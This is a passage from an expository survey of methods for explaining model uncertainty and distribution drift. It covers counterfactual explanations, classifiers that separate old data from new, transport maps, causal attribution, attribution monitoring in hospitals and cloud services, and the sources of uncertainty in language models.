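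CLUE displays the sum of two changes, one from the original input to its reconstruction and one from the reconstruction to the final counterfactual. Only the second comes from the search. A user can check whether the first is distorting the explanation by measuring the network's uncertainty about the reconstruction. If it has already fallen, the explanation reflects the autoencoder more than the network. Antorán and colleagues therefore treat reconstruction error as contamination, while Wang and colleagues use it as the explanation. Both can be right about their own systems, because the decoder in RUE works from the predictor's compressed representation and CLUE's autoencoder is a separate model. But in either case, a poorly trained decoder will cause uncertainty to be attributed to features that the predictor handles without difficulty.

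### Many answers for one input

A single input can have several good counterfactuals. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE repeatedly on the same input, adding small random changes to the starting code. One input, from a dataset on reoffending, described a woman over 45 who faced a felony charge and had one previous conviction. The network became sufficiently certain when CLUE changed her charge to a misdemeanour and removed the previous conviction. It also became sufficiently certain when CLUE kept both but changed her to a man aged between 25 and 45. For ambiguous digits, different runs produced clear examples of different digits.

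An explanation that shows only one of these can mislead. Readers might attribute the network's uncertainty to her criminal record if they see only the first, or to her age and sex if they see only the second. For a digit, seeing both a clear 4 and a clear 9 is more informative than seeing either alone, because it shows that the uncertainty is between those two digits.

Dan Ley, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller aimed for this variety. Their δ-CLUE (2021) returns a set of counterfactuals, all within a fixed distance δ of the original input in the space of latent codes. Many counterfactuals in these sets were near-duplicates, so in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) they added a version that rewards differences between the counterfactuals. The same paper introduced a method that learns one transformation for a whole group of uncertain inputs,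 which avoids a separate search for each. A set is more informative than a single counterfactual, but someone still has to choose δ and the number of examples, and a longer list is harder to act on.

Counterfactuals also leave open which of the changes mattered. If CLUE alters an applicant's income, age and credit history together, the size of each change is a poor guide to its effect, because a large change in age may have done nothing to the entropy. Iker Perez and colleagues, in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2022), address this by combining counterfactuals with path integrals. They find a counterfactual on which the model is confident, follow a path between it and the original, and add up each feature's effect on the uncertainty along the way:

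A(i) = ∫ (∂H/∂xᵢ) (dxᵢ/dt) dt

Here t marks the position on the path. If the path runs all the way from the counterfactual to the original input, the attributions add up to the difference in uncertainty between the two. A feature that changes without affecting the entropy receives an attribution of zero. Sensitivity analysis fails when the slope at the original input is zero, as it is for the applicant at 50%. This method still works there because the slopes along the rest of the path are not zero. Perez and colleagues use a generative model to keep the path close to realistic inputs. The attributions still depend on that model and on which counterfactual the path starts from. For the woman in the reoffending data, the method would attribute the uncertainty to different features depending on which of the two counterfactuals it started from.

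## The view that drift is a change in the data and should be explained as one

When pressure readings in a drinking-water network start to drift, the cause may be a leak, a broken sensor or a public holiday, when people use water at different times. The network's operators need to know what changed, and they may not be running a predictive model.

On this view, drift is a change in the world, so an explanation should describe that change regardless of which model is in use. The description stays valid when engineers replace the model, and it can serve several models that share the same data. The simplest descriptions also don't require knowing outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, which may take years to learn.

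### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, turn the comparison into a prediction task. (They use "concept drift" for any drift.) In the simplest version they label each record as old or new, train a classifier to predict the label from the rest of the record, and then explain the classifier with an ordinary explanation method. Bayes' theorem justifies this:

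P(x | new) / P(x) = P(new | x) / P(new)

The left side is how common a record x is in the new data relative to all the data. The right side is the chance that x is new, which the classifier estimates, divided by the overall share of new records. Suppose a bank compares 1,000 old applications with 1,000 new ones, and 100 of the old applicants and 300 of the new ones are under 25. A good classifier that uses only age gives someone under 25 a 75% chance of being new, which is 1.5 times the overall share of 50%. If the best possible classifier gave every applicant 50%, there would be no drift to explain.

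One way to explain the classifier is permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the classifier performs. Hinder and colleagues simulated pressure readings in a water network with realistic demand and made two sensors faulty at different times. Permutation importance, updated as the readings came in, identified the faulty sensors after some delay.

The explanation depends on how good the classifier is. In a larger test, Hinder and colleagues altered one to five features partway through streams of 1,000 records. They trained models to predict when each record was observed and checked whether the importance scores ranked the altered features above the others, with 0.5 again meaning chance. When they added 3 to one standardised feature, a random forest scored 1.00, while a linear model did no better than chance. They suggest that a linear model cannot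 learn the task, but it should easily detect a constant added to one feature, so the way they fitted it may also be to blame. The linear model's importance scores still produce a ranking, which an operator could mistake for an explanation. Testing the model on records held back from training would reveal the problem.

A strong model can also mislead. The random forest scored 1.00 when one feature moved by 3, but only 0.67 when five did. This is probably because the forest can use any of the five to date a record, so shuffling one of them barely worsens its predictions. Drift that leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged is also hard to find. In a test where the drift consisted of shuffling one feature's values, which changed only its relation to the other features, the forest scored 0.84 and a neural network 0.59.

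A ranking of features also leaves out how they changed. In an earlier paper, Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, paired typical records from one period with similar records from the other. To choose the typical records, they score each x by

C(x) = P(x) × [1 − H(x)]

where, for two periods, H(x) is the entropy in bits of the classifier's prediction of the period. A kind of record that is equally common in both periods scores zero. If it occurs in only one period, its score depends only on how common it is, which keeps out freak cases. The method takes the peaks of C and matches each to a record from the other period, choosing the matches together to keep the total distance small.

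In the 2023 paper, Hinder and colleagues tried counterfactuals on a stream of handwritten digits that changed from 1s, 3s and 4s to 7s, 8s and 4s. The method ignored the 4s and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s. These pairs reflect visual similarity, since no 1 turned into a 7 in the stream. In another test, grey foxes replaced red ones in a stream of animal photographs, and the counterfactuals changed the fur colour but left the animal's posture almost the same. The image generator already worked with classes of animals, and Hinder and colleagues doubt it would do as well on drift that does not match its classes.

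### Moving the old data onto the new

Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe drift with a transport map, which moves each old record so that together the records resemble the new data. Many maps would do this, and optimal transport selects the one that moves the records as little as possible. But that map may move every record differently, in which case people can't interpret it. Kulinski and Inouye therefore restrict the choice to simple maps. A k-sparse map may change only k features. A k-cluster map divides the records into k groups and moves every record in a group by the same amount.

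A simple map usually misses part of the drift, so they report how much it accounts for:

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved old data, new data) / W²(old data, new data)

W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared movement that turns one dataset into the other. Suppose half of a shop's customers spent $50 a month and the other half spent $100, and the two groups now spend $40 and $110. The average is still $75, so a comparison of averages explains 0% of the change. A two-cluster map that moves the first group down by $10 and the second up by $10 explains 100%.

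With real data, an explanation of drift has to trade simplicity against completeness. Kulinski and Inouye compared online comments about women with comments about men, using a vocabulary of almost 30,000 words. A map that shifted ten words by the same amount in every comment explained 2.8% of the difference. A map that could change ten words differently in each comment explained 16.8%. The second map is harder to interpret, even though it also uses only ten words, because "add *man*" no longer means the same change in every comment. It also still leaves more than four-fifths of the difference unexplained.

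Kulinski and Inouye also compared men with women in 1994 US census data, using age, education and whether a person earned more than $50,000. Women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn that much. Their four-cluster map showed the largest gap among middle-aged people with bachelor's degrees, where nearly 100% of the men and 38% of the women were high earners. They suggest that a programme against inequality could focus on this group. But income helped define the clusters, so the men were in this one partly because they earned a lot, and the two percentages do not compare all men and women of that age and education.

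Kulinski and Inouye also studied tissue images from five hospitals. Single pixels mean little in these images, so instead of using readable maps, they trained a network to redraw each image in the style of another hospital. The resulting pairs clearly showed that the hospitals stained their samples differently. Similar networks can fail when the content of the images changes, for example from people in hats to bald people. The readable maps also rely on distances that depend on the scale of each feature, so recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars can change the explanation.

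### Swapping one mechanism at a time

If people become better educated and their incomes rise as a result, a transport map shows two changes. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, would count only one, because income still depends on education as it did before. They start from a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph divides the joint distribution of the variables into mechanisms:

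P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ)

The analyst estimates each mechanism twice, once from the old data and once from the new. To explain a change in the average of a target such as income, the analyst calculates that average under every combination of old and new mechanisms. Shapley values then divide the total change among the mechanisms, as they divided the rise in a bank's approval rate between employment and wages.

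The method assumes that the graph is correct and the same in both periods, and that one mechanism can change without altering the others. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses the same attribution method with a graph learned from data.

Two samples from an unchanged population will differ by chance, which would give every mechanism a small share of the change. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test whether each variable still depends on the time period after accounting for its direct causes. If the test finds no dependence, they estimate that variable's mechanism from the combined data and assign it no share of the change.

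In simulations with two to five variables and linear relations, they gave the method the correct graph and compared its attributions with the true ones. With 500 records, linear regression gave an average total error of 0.29, for mechanisms that had shifted by between 1 and 5. Boosted decision trees, which assume less about the relations, were less accurate and remained so as the samples grew. So even with a correct graph, the attributions can be wrong if the mechanisms are hard to estimate.

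Budhathoki and colleagues also used the 1994 census data. Their graph has arrows from education to occupation and income, and from occupation to income. They attributed almost none of the income gap between men and women to the mechanism for income and almost all of it to the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education worked in different jobs. This result does not show that men and women in the same job were paid equally, because the data record only whether someone earned more than $50,000. The graph also omits age, which Kulinski and Inouye included.

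Five years later, Amazon researchers, including two who had proposed the method, tested it by trying to explain changes in two sellers' revenue from two years of daily records (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*). Month-to-month results were too variable to be statistically significant, so they compared whole years. For a graph of 34 variables, a single estimate could take minutes and its confidence interval more than ten minutes, which is too slow for routine monitoring.

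They also compared the method with the simple arithmetic that businesses often use, and got different results for which factors mattered most. Suppose a product's price rises from $10 to $12. Under the old pattern of demand, sales would have fallen from 100 units to 90. But demand has also grown by 5 units at every price, so the shop sells 95. Revenue rises by $140, from $1,000 to $1,140.

| Method | Credit to price | Credit to demand |
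|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | +$200 | −$60 |
| Shapley values | +$85 | +$55 |
| Fixed order | +$80 | +$60 |

The simple arithmetic attributes the fall in sales to demand, although demand grew and the higher price caused the fall. The other two methods use the causal link from price to sales. Shapley values average the results of changing price first and changing demand first. Zhou and colleagues use only the price-first order, arguing that price comes before sales in the graph and that Shapley values average over impossible orders.

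Their argument is doubtful, because price can affect sales whether it rose before or after demand grew, and demand could easily have grown while the shop still charged $10. In their simulations, the fixed order came closest to the truth when both mechanisms had changed, but they had used that order to define the truth. When only the price had changed, both causal methods came close to the truth.

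Amazon now uses the fixed-order method to monitor more than 130 business metrics. The system keeps the simple arithmetic for most of them and adds causal links only where domain knowledge strongly supports them. One analysis took 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than with the method of Budhathoki and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the system's explanations of real changes were correct.

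### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Budhathoki's swaps can also explain changes in a model's behavior in terms of changes in the data. Bewley and colleagues adapted them to a model's average prediction. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, adapted them to its performance, so that a change in performance is attributed to a mechanism only if the mechanism's change affects the model's errors.

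Nobody can observe a model's errors on a mixture of old and new mechanisms, because no such population exists. Zhang and colleagues estimate those errors by reweighting the old records. If a kind of patient is twice as common in the mixture as in the old data, the model's errors on those patients count double. The weights come from classifiers that distinguish old records from new ones. Reweighting cannot account for kinds of patient that never occur in the old data, so the method assumes the mixture contains none.

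They tested it on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on records from the US Midwest and applied to the South. To create a known problem, they removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and trained a new model, its performance in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining with the 250 Southern records they had allowed themselves to use, either alone or merged with the original data. The test confirms that the method can find a shift the researchers planted, but they had no known answer against which to check its explanation of the other 70%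 of the loss.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, ask for less knowledge. They need no causal graph, only labelled records from both periods, and they separate the effect of changed inputs from the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The difficulty is that the relation can be compared only for inputs that occur in both periods. They therefore construct a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

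s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new data. For example, suppose a loan model's only input is the applicant's type of work, and its accuracy has fallen from 84% to 66%:

| Type of work | Old share | New share | Shared distribution | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 40% | 2/3 | 90% | 84% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 1/3 | 60% | 54% |
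| Gig work | 0% | 20% | 0 | none | 54% |
| All applicants | | | | 84% | 66% |

For salaried applicants, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267, and for the self-employed 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133. Scaled to add up to one, these become two-thirds and one-third. The calculation then goes from the old data to the new in three steps:

1. With the old accuracies, moving from the old mix of applicants to the shared mix lowers accuracy from 84% to 80%. These 4 points come from a larger share of applicants who were always hard to predict.
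2. Keeping the shared mix and switching to the new accuracies lowers it from 80% to 74%. These 6 points come from a changed relation between type of work and repayment.
3. With the new accuracies, moving from the shared mix to the new mix lowers it from 74% to 66%. These 8 points come from applicants who were rare or absent before, together with the further rise in self-employment.

Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting the old data if the first part is large and collecting records of the unfamiliar cases if the third is. A large second part may call for new labelled data or additional features. They admit that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The second part can also depend on the shared distribution. In this example, the second part would be 6 points for any mix of salaried and self-employed applicants, because accuracy fell by 6 points in both groups.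 If accuracy had fallen only among the self-employed, the second part would depend on their share of that distribution.

In practice there are too many combinations of inputs for such a table, so a classifier again estimates how likely each record is to be new. Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted employment from census data but did not have education as an input. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. After they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

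This success also shows that the categories depend on what the analyst has measured. People in Maryland had more education, which affects employment. This difference is a change in the inputs if the data include education, but it looked like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when education was left out. A "changed relation" may therefore mean only that a column is missing. The decomposition does not show which one, and Cai and colleagues knew to add education because they had removed it themselves.

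Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, go on to divide such parts among individual features. They need no full causal graph, but the analyst must separate baseline features, such as age and sex, from the rest, such as diagnoses. To score a set of diagnoses s, they calculate

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

where Δ is the loss of accuracy within a baseline group when all the diagnoses shift, and Δₛ is the loss when only those in s do. Suppose two equally large groups lose 10 and 20 points, and a shift in one diagnosis alone would cost each group 10 points. That diagnosis scores 1 − (0 + 100)/(100 + 400) = 0.8. Shapley values then turn the scores of all the sets into one number per diagnosis. Without a graph, "only those in s shift" has no single meaning, so Feng and colleagues assume that the other diagnoses respond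 to those in s as they did before. They use a similar score for changes in the relation between features and outcomes.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted whether people had public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because the relation between the features and insurance changed, and income contributed most. They suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states, but they did not test this.

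In a second case, a hospital's model for predicting readmission was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% accurate for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop in accuracy came from changed inputs. Comparing averages showed significant differences in nearly every feature, which gave the hospital little idea of where to start. The method of Feng and colleagues gave most of the weight to two diagnoses: conditions related to drugs or toxins, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish which diagnosis mattered more.

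## The view that drift should be explained by its effect on the model

When a hospital's patients or a bank's applicants change, they usually change in many ways at once, and most of those changes may not affect what the model does. A loan model that never uses an applicant's email provider behaves the same if everyone switches provider. On this view, an explanation of drift should cover only the changes that altered the model's behavior.

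Google has used this approach for a model that recommends content to billions of users. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe an alert in October 2019, when one feature suddenly began contributing less to the model's predictions and the model's accuracy dropped sharply. After an engineer retrained the model, two other features took over and the accuracy recovered. The alert identified the feature, but people had to find the cause, which was an infrastructure migration that left the feature missing for many inputs.

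### Telling old attributions from new ones

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, train a classifier to tell old data from new, as Hinder and colleagues do, but they give it the model's attributions instead of the records. These attributions are Shapley values for the model's predictions on the new records and on old records the model was not trained on. If the classifier does no better than chance on held-out attributions, they conclude that the features affect the model's predictions as before. Otherwise, the coefficients of the classifier, which is linear, indicate which features' attributions have changed.

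For a linear model with independent features, the attribution for feature j is

φⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is the model's coefficient for the feature and μⱼ is the feature's average in the old data. If the model ignores a feature, aⱼ is zero and the attribution stays at zero however much the feature changes. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation by adding 1 to a feature that had no bearing on the outcome. A statistical test detected the change in the inputs, but found no change in the attributions or the predictions.

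Attributions can also change when the distribution of predictions does not. Suppose a model adds two features, the first ranging evenly from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and the two then swap ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, with an average of 2, but the average attribution rises from 0 to 1 for the first feature and falls from 0 to −1 for the second. Whether this deserves an alarm is debatable, because the model is as accurate as before if the outcome is still the sum of the two features.

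The method can also detect a change in how features relate to each other. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two uncorrelated features, then raised their correlation to 0.2 without changing either feature's own distribution. Testing each feature separately showed no change, but testing their attributions showed a clear one, because each attribution is about half of the product, and the product's average had risen from 0 to 0.2. Taly and Sato point out that tracking attributions one at a time can miss such a change if the model has no interactions. The linear formula above is an example, since each attribution depends on only one feature.

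Mougan and colleagues used census data from California in 2014 to train a model that predicted whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from across the US. Its attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. For a model that predicted employment, the classifier scored below 0.60, not far above chance, everywhere except Puerto Rico. For a model that predicted income, the biggest change was in Kansas, and the features responsible included place of birth and race. Moving from California to Kansas therefore affected the income model much more than the employment model. There is no known answer to check these results against, and Mougan and colleagues did not report whether the models became less accurate in the places where their attributions changed most.

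They acknowledge that the method cannot detect concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy. A fixed model's attributions, like entropy, don't change when only the outcomes change. Taly and Sato give an example that is more damaging to this view, because the inputs do change, and the change makes the model wrong without affecting its behaviour. The outcome is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. In the training data the second feature is always 0, so the model learns to copy the first feature and is always right. If the second feature becomes 1 for everyone, the model is always wrong, but the second feature's attribution is still zero.

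### Dividing a prediction shift among subgroups

Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research developed ShapShift, a method that attributes a change in a model's average prediction to subgroups whose share of the data has changed. It takes those subgroups from decision trees.

A decision tree sends each record through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which gives the prediction. The average prediction depends only on the share of records reaching each test that pass it. Suppose a bank's tree first tests whether applicants have a job and then whether those with jobs earn less than $50,000. It predicts a 10% chance of repayment for people without jobs, 50% for low earners and 90% for the rest. If the share of applicants with jobs rises from 50% to 75%, and the share of low earners among them falls from 50% to 25%, the average prediction rises from 40% to 62.5%.

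If only employment had changed, the average would be 55%, and if only earnings had changed, it would be 45%. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders gives Shapley values of 16.25 points for employment and 6.25 for earnings, which add up to the 22.5-point rise. Bewley and colleagues give a similar example with three tests, where the average prediction rises by 0.26. A fall in the share of records passing the first test drives the rise, a change in another share partly offsets it, and the share that stayed the same has a value of zero.

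Using shares within groups avoids a problem with shares of all applicants, which have to add up to 100%. If an analyst raises the proportion of employed low earners from 10% to 30%, the other proportions must shrink, and there are many ways to shrink them. In one test that used shares of all applicants, part of the shift was attributed to a subgroup whose proportion had not changed.

Most models in use combine many trees, so one tree's shares no longer determine the average prediction. Suppose the bank's tree belongs to a forest, and other trees in the forest use applicants' savings. If more of the people without jobs have savings, the forest's average prediction for them might rise from 10% to 20%. ShapShift adds all such changes within leaves to the Shapley calculation as one extra factor and labels its value "unexplained":

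| Factor | Single tree (points) | Forest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More applicants have jobs | 16.25 | 15.00 |
| Fewer of them are low earners | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Unexplained changes within leaves | 0 | 3.75 |
| Total rise | 22.50 | 25.00 |

Here the tree leaves 15% of the forest's shift unexplained. In the corresponding example from Bewley and colleagues, about 28% of the shift is unexplained (0.096 of 0.341).

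The method repeats this calculation for every tree and keeps the one with the smallest unexplained share. Bewley and colleagues applied it to a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant. The average prediction was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported in that month. The unexplained share ranged from 31.2% for the worst tree to 0.4% for the best, averaging 11.5%. The best tree attributed most of the fall to one change, an increase in cases with low values for "normal nucleoli", one of nine measurements of the cells. The method does not show whether the tumours themselves had changed or laboratories had changed how they tested them.

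### Choosing the most complete tree

The 0.4% figure is correct for that tree, but it is less impressive after a search through 100 trees, and it doesn't make that tree's explanation the only good one. Another tree might leave 1% unexplained and attribute the drift to different subgroups. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that each attribution depends on the other factors in the calculation, and advise presenting all of them together.

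Changes within leaves can also cancel out. If the forest's predictions rise by 10 points in one leaf and fall by 10 in another of the same size, the unexplained part can be zero even though the tree has missed both changes. Searching for the smallest unexplained share favours trees in which this happens. Bewley and colleagues found that the share tended to fall as they added trees to a forest, and suggest that having more candidates to choose from outweighed the model's greater complexity. Some of that improvement may come from changes that cancel by chance. Recalculating the share on records not used to choose the tree would show how much of the improvement was due to chance, but would not reveal changes that consistently cancel.

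Reporting the unexplained part is still useful. Shapley values always add up to the total, so without this term even a poor choice of subgroups would appear to explain the whole shift. An analyst who sees that most of the shift is unexplained can discard the result.

This matters most for neural networks, which have no trees of their own. For these, ShapShift grows a separate tree, called a surrogate, and measures the network's average prediction in each leaf. The usual way of growing a surrogate groups records with similar predictions. Bewley and colleagues instead choose tests that keep this quantity small for each leaf l:

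I(l) = [P(l) + Q(l)] × |m_Q(l) − m_P(l)|

P(l) and Q(l) are the shares of old and new records that fall in leaf l, and m_P(l) and m_Q(l) are the network's average predictions for those records. Because the measure uses absolute differences, a rise in one leaf cannot cancel a fall in another. On a diabetes dataset, a ten-leaf surrogate grown in the usual way left 73% of the shift unexplained, compared with 8.1% for one grown in the new way.

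Bewley and colleagues then tested the method on 250 shifts in US census data, each between two randomly chosen combinations of state and year. The models predicted employment, income, health insurance, recent moves or commuting time. With eight-leaf trees, the unexplained share averaged less than 6% for every kind of model, though it was occasionally much higher. Using the median tree of a forest instead of the best one made this share substantially higher. In every test, they had trained the model on both the old and the new data. A deployed model has usually not seen the new data, so the results may not hold in the situation the method is meant for.

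Bewley and colleagues warn that a surrogate may credit a feature the network ignores if that feature is correlated with one the network uses. To catch this, they reweighted the old records so that one subgroup had the same share as in the new data, then checked whether the average prediction moved as the attributions implied. The median correlation between the implied and actual changes was above 0.998 for every kind of model. However, reweighting keeps each record intact, so giving more weight to older applicants also gives more weight to their longer credit histories. An attribution to age could therefore pass the test even if the network never used age.

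ShapShift can use the same calculation to divide up a change in the model's average uncertainty if an analyst replaces each prediction with its entropy, but the experiments cover only predictions.

### Attribution monitoring as a commercial service

Cloud companies sell simpler versions of these ideas, which track each feature's attributions and send an alert when they change. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning has a built-in signal for attribution drift. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists attribution as a monitoring objective in the newest version of Model Monitoring, which is still in preview. Google's service compares the average absolute attribution in production with that in the training data or earlier production data. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* recommends adding up the attributions of related features, such as those describing the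 type of loan, and tracking the total. An average of absolute values ignores direction, so a feature that used to raise every prediction by 0.2 and now lowers every one by 0.2 would not trigger an alert.

Amazon's service compares rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* imagines a college admissions model whose attributions in training were 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In production they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the order. The service calculates

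NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

where a is a feature's attribution in training, fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in training and f′ᵢ is the one ranked i-th in production. A score of 1 means that the order has not changed. The reversed order scores 0.69, and the service raises an alert below 0.90. By the same formula, test scores and grades could swap places without an alert, because the score would be 0.93. The production attributions matter only through their order, so they could all shrink by half and the score would still be 1.

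AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes a replacement that covers attribution drift, but gives replacement instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report a failure that may also come from comparing rankings. When they added noise to datasets on credit, crime and consumer spending, models could lose accuracy while their most important features stayed the same. False positives also rose for protected groups without a change in the attributions. But Zafar and colleagues compared only which features had the largest average attributions and in what order. A classifier of the kind Mougan and colleagues use might have found differences that don't appear in these summaries.

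### Emergency admissions during Covid-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested attribution tracking on records from the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained a model on 40,309 visits to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted, then applied it to 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from its first weeks. The model's score for ranking admitted patients above discharged ones fell from 0.856 to 0.826, where 0.5 is again chance.

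Admissions became more common during the pandemic, which made the attributions larger overall. To compare features over time, Duckworth and colleagues divided each absolute attribution by the total for that visit and averaged the results by week. Respiration rate and mode of arrival became more important, and main complaint became less important. These changes had both medical and administrative causes. Fewer people with minor injuries walked in, and staff recorded vital signs more often. The record system initially had no category for Covid-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". Even after the hospital added the category, a model trained earlier would have treated it as missing information.

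The hospital could have used these findings to decide what to investigate, but Duckworth and colleagues analysed old records and did not run a live warning system. The importance of respiration rate had also risen in December 2019, possibly because of flu, while the model's performance was stable. An alert then might have been useful to doctors watching for an outbreak, but it would have been a false alarm about the model.

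Duckworth and colleagues also propose that if performance falls while attributions stay stable, the cause must be concept drift. Taly and Sato's example contradicts this. Their model fails because an input it ignores has changed, while the relation between the two inputs and the outcome has stayed the same.

A later study of a hospital in Western Australia suggests that the pandemic results give too narrow a picture of performance. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an admissions model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its score for ranking patients averaged 0.875, slightly better than its initial 0.860. But its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day grew from almost zero to 7.4. Retraining every six months reduced this to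 4.0. A model can rank patients correctly while overestimating or underestimating everyone's risk. Tracking normalised attributions, as Duckworth and colleagues do, could miss this too, because dividing by the total removes information about the size of the predictions.

### Whether the attributions change first

Changes in attributions can give early warning only if they come before the model fails. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, note that earlier work, including that of Duckworth and Mougan, had not tested this timing. Their paper tests it on models that classify graphs, such as networks of financial transactions. Each model produced sets of possible answers that were supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time, and the test measured whether attributions changed before this rate fell.

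The researchers expected the attributions to give early warning only if the model had a fallback. For example, a model might be able to recognise a type of network from either of two patterns of connections. As one pattern fades, the model relies more on the other, so the attributions change while the predictions remain correct. The results supported this. When one pattern gradually disappeared, the warning came a median of 29 batches early, at 64 graphs per batch, for models that could cope without that pattern. For models that could not, the attributions typically changed only after the failure.

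Across all the models, their main measure gave a median warning of 8 to 13 steps in three kinds of gradual drift. In a fourth kind, the median warning came 14 steps late, although a second measure they added afterwards gave an early one. There was no advance warning of sudden drift. When they made the background connections denser, the 90% guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the main measure never reacted.

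In the simulations, monitoring only the structure of the graphs worked at least as well as using attributions. With thresholds set to avoid false alarms, one structural measure gave 8 steps of warning, compared with 3 for the main attribution measure, and it also detected the denser background. The model's own uncertainty gave no early warning at any threshold. On real transaction networks that were not drifting, however, the structural measures raised false alarms and the main attribution measure did not.

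## The view that a language model can say why it is unsure

Suppose a fact-checker gives a language model a health claim and two articles about it, and the model replies that it is 73% confident the claim is true. The number doesn't help the fact-checker decide what to read next, but a sentence such as "the two articles disagree about the dose" would, and a language model can write one. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, and add that a hedge such as "I'm not sure" is no better than a number, because it doesn't identify the source of the doubt and often doesn't match the model's actual uncertainty.

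A sentence can also express things that an attribution can't. An attribution might highlight the dose in both articles, but it wouldn't show that the two figures contradict each other.

### Where a language model's uncertainty comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. A common way to measure the model's uncertainty is to ask the question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If three of five answers name one actor and two name another, the entropy is 0.97 bits.

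Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, try to find the source of this disagreement by varying one thing at a time:

| Suspected source | What varies | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Five paraphrases of the question | Ask the user to clarify |
| Missing knowledge | Five versions of the model, fine-tuned with different random seeds | Look the answer up or add training data |
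| Random decoding | Five random draws of the answer | Change how the model draws its tokens |

They tested how well each score predicted wrong answers, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. On trivia questions, the paraphrase score reached 0.761 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, and the decoding score reached 0.731 for a smaller Llama model. The missing-knowledge score reached only 0.50 for both models, even though trivia mainly tests knowledge. On school mathematics, no score exceeded 0.598.

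The measurements also don't fully support the labels. One example is a question about which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on a particular date in 1993. The model's answers to five paraphrases disagreed, which gave an "input ambiguity" score of 0.72. But the question appears to have only one answer, and a paraphrase with the same meaning would preserve any ambiguity it had. The model may instead lack the relevant knowledge, so that small changes in wording change its guess. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the three sources of uncertainty overlap and that their scores do not add up to a total.

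Researchers don't agree on a list of sources either. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, distinguish four: the input, the model's parameters, its probabilities for each token and the decoding process. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes a source missing from the table above, namely questions with several correct answers. A model asked to name a desert animal may give a different one each time and always be right.

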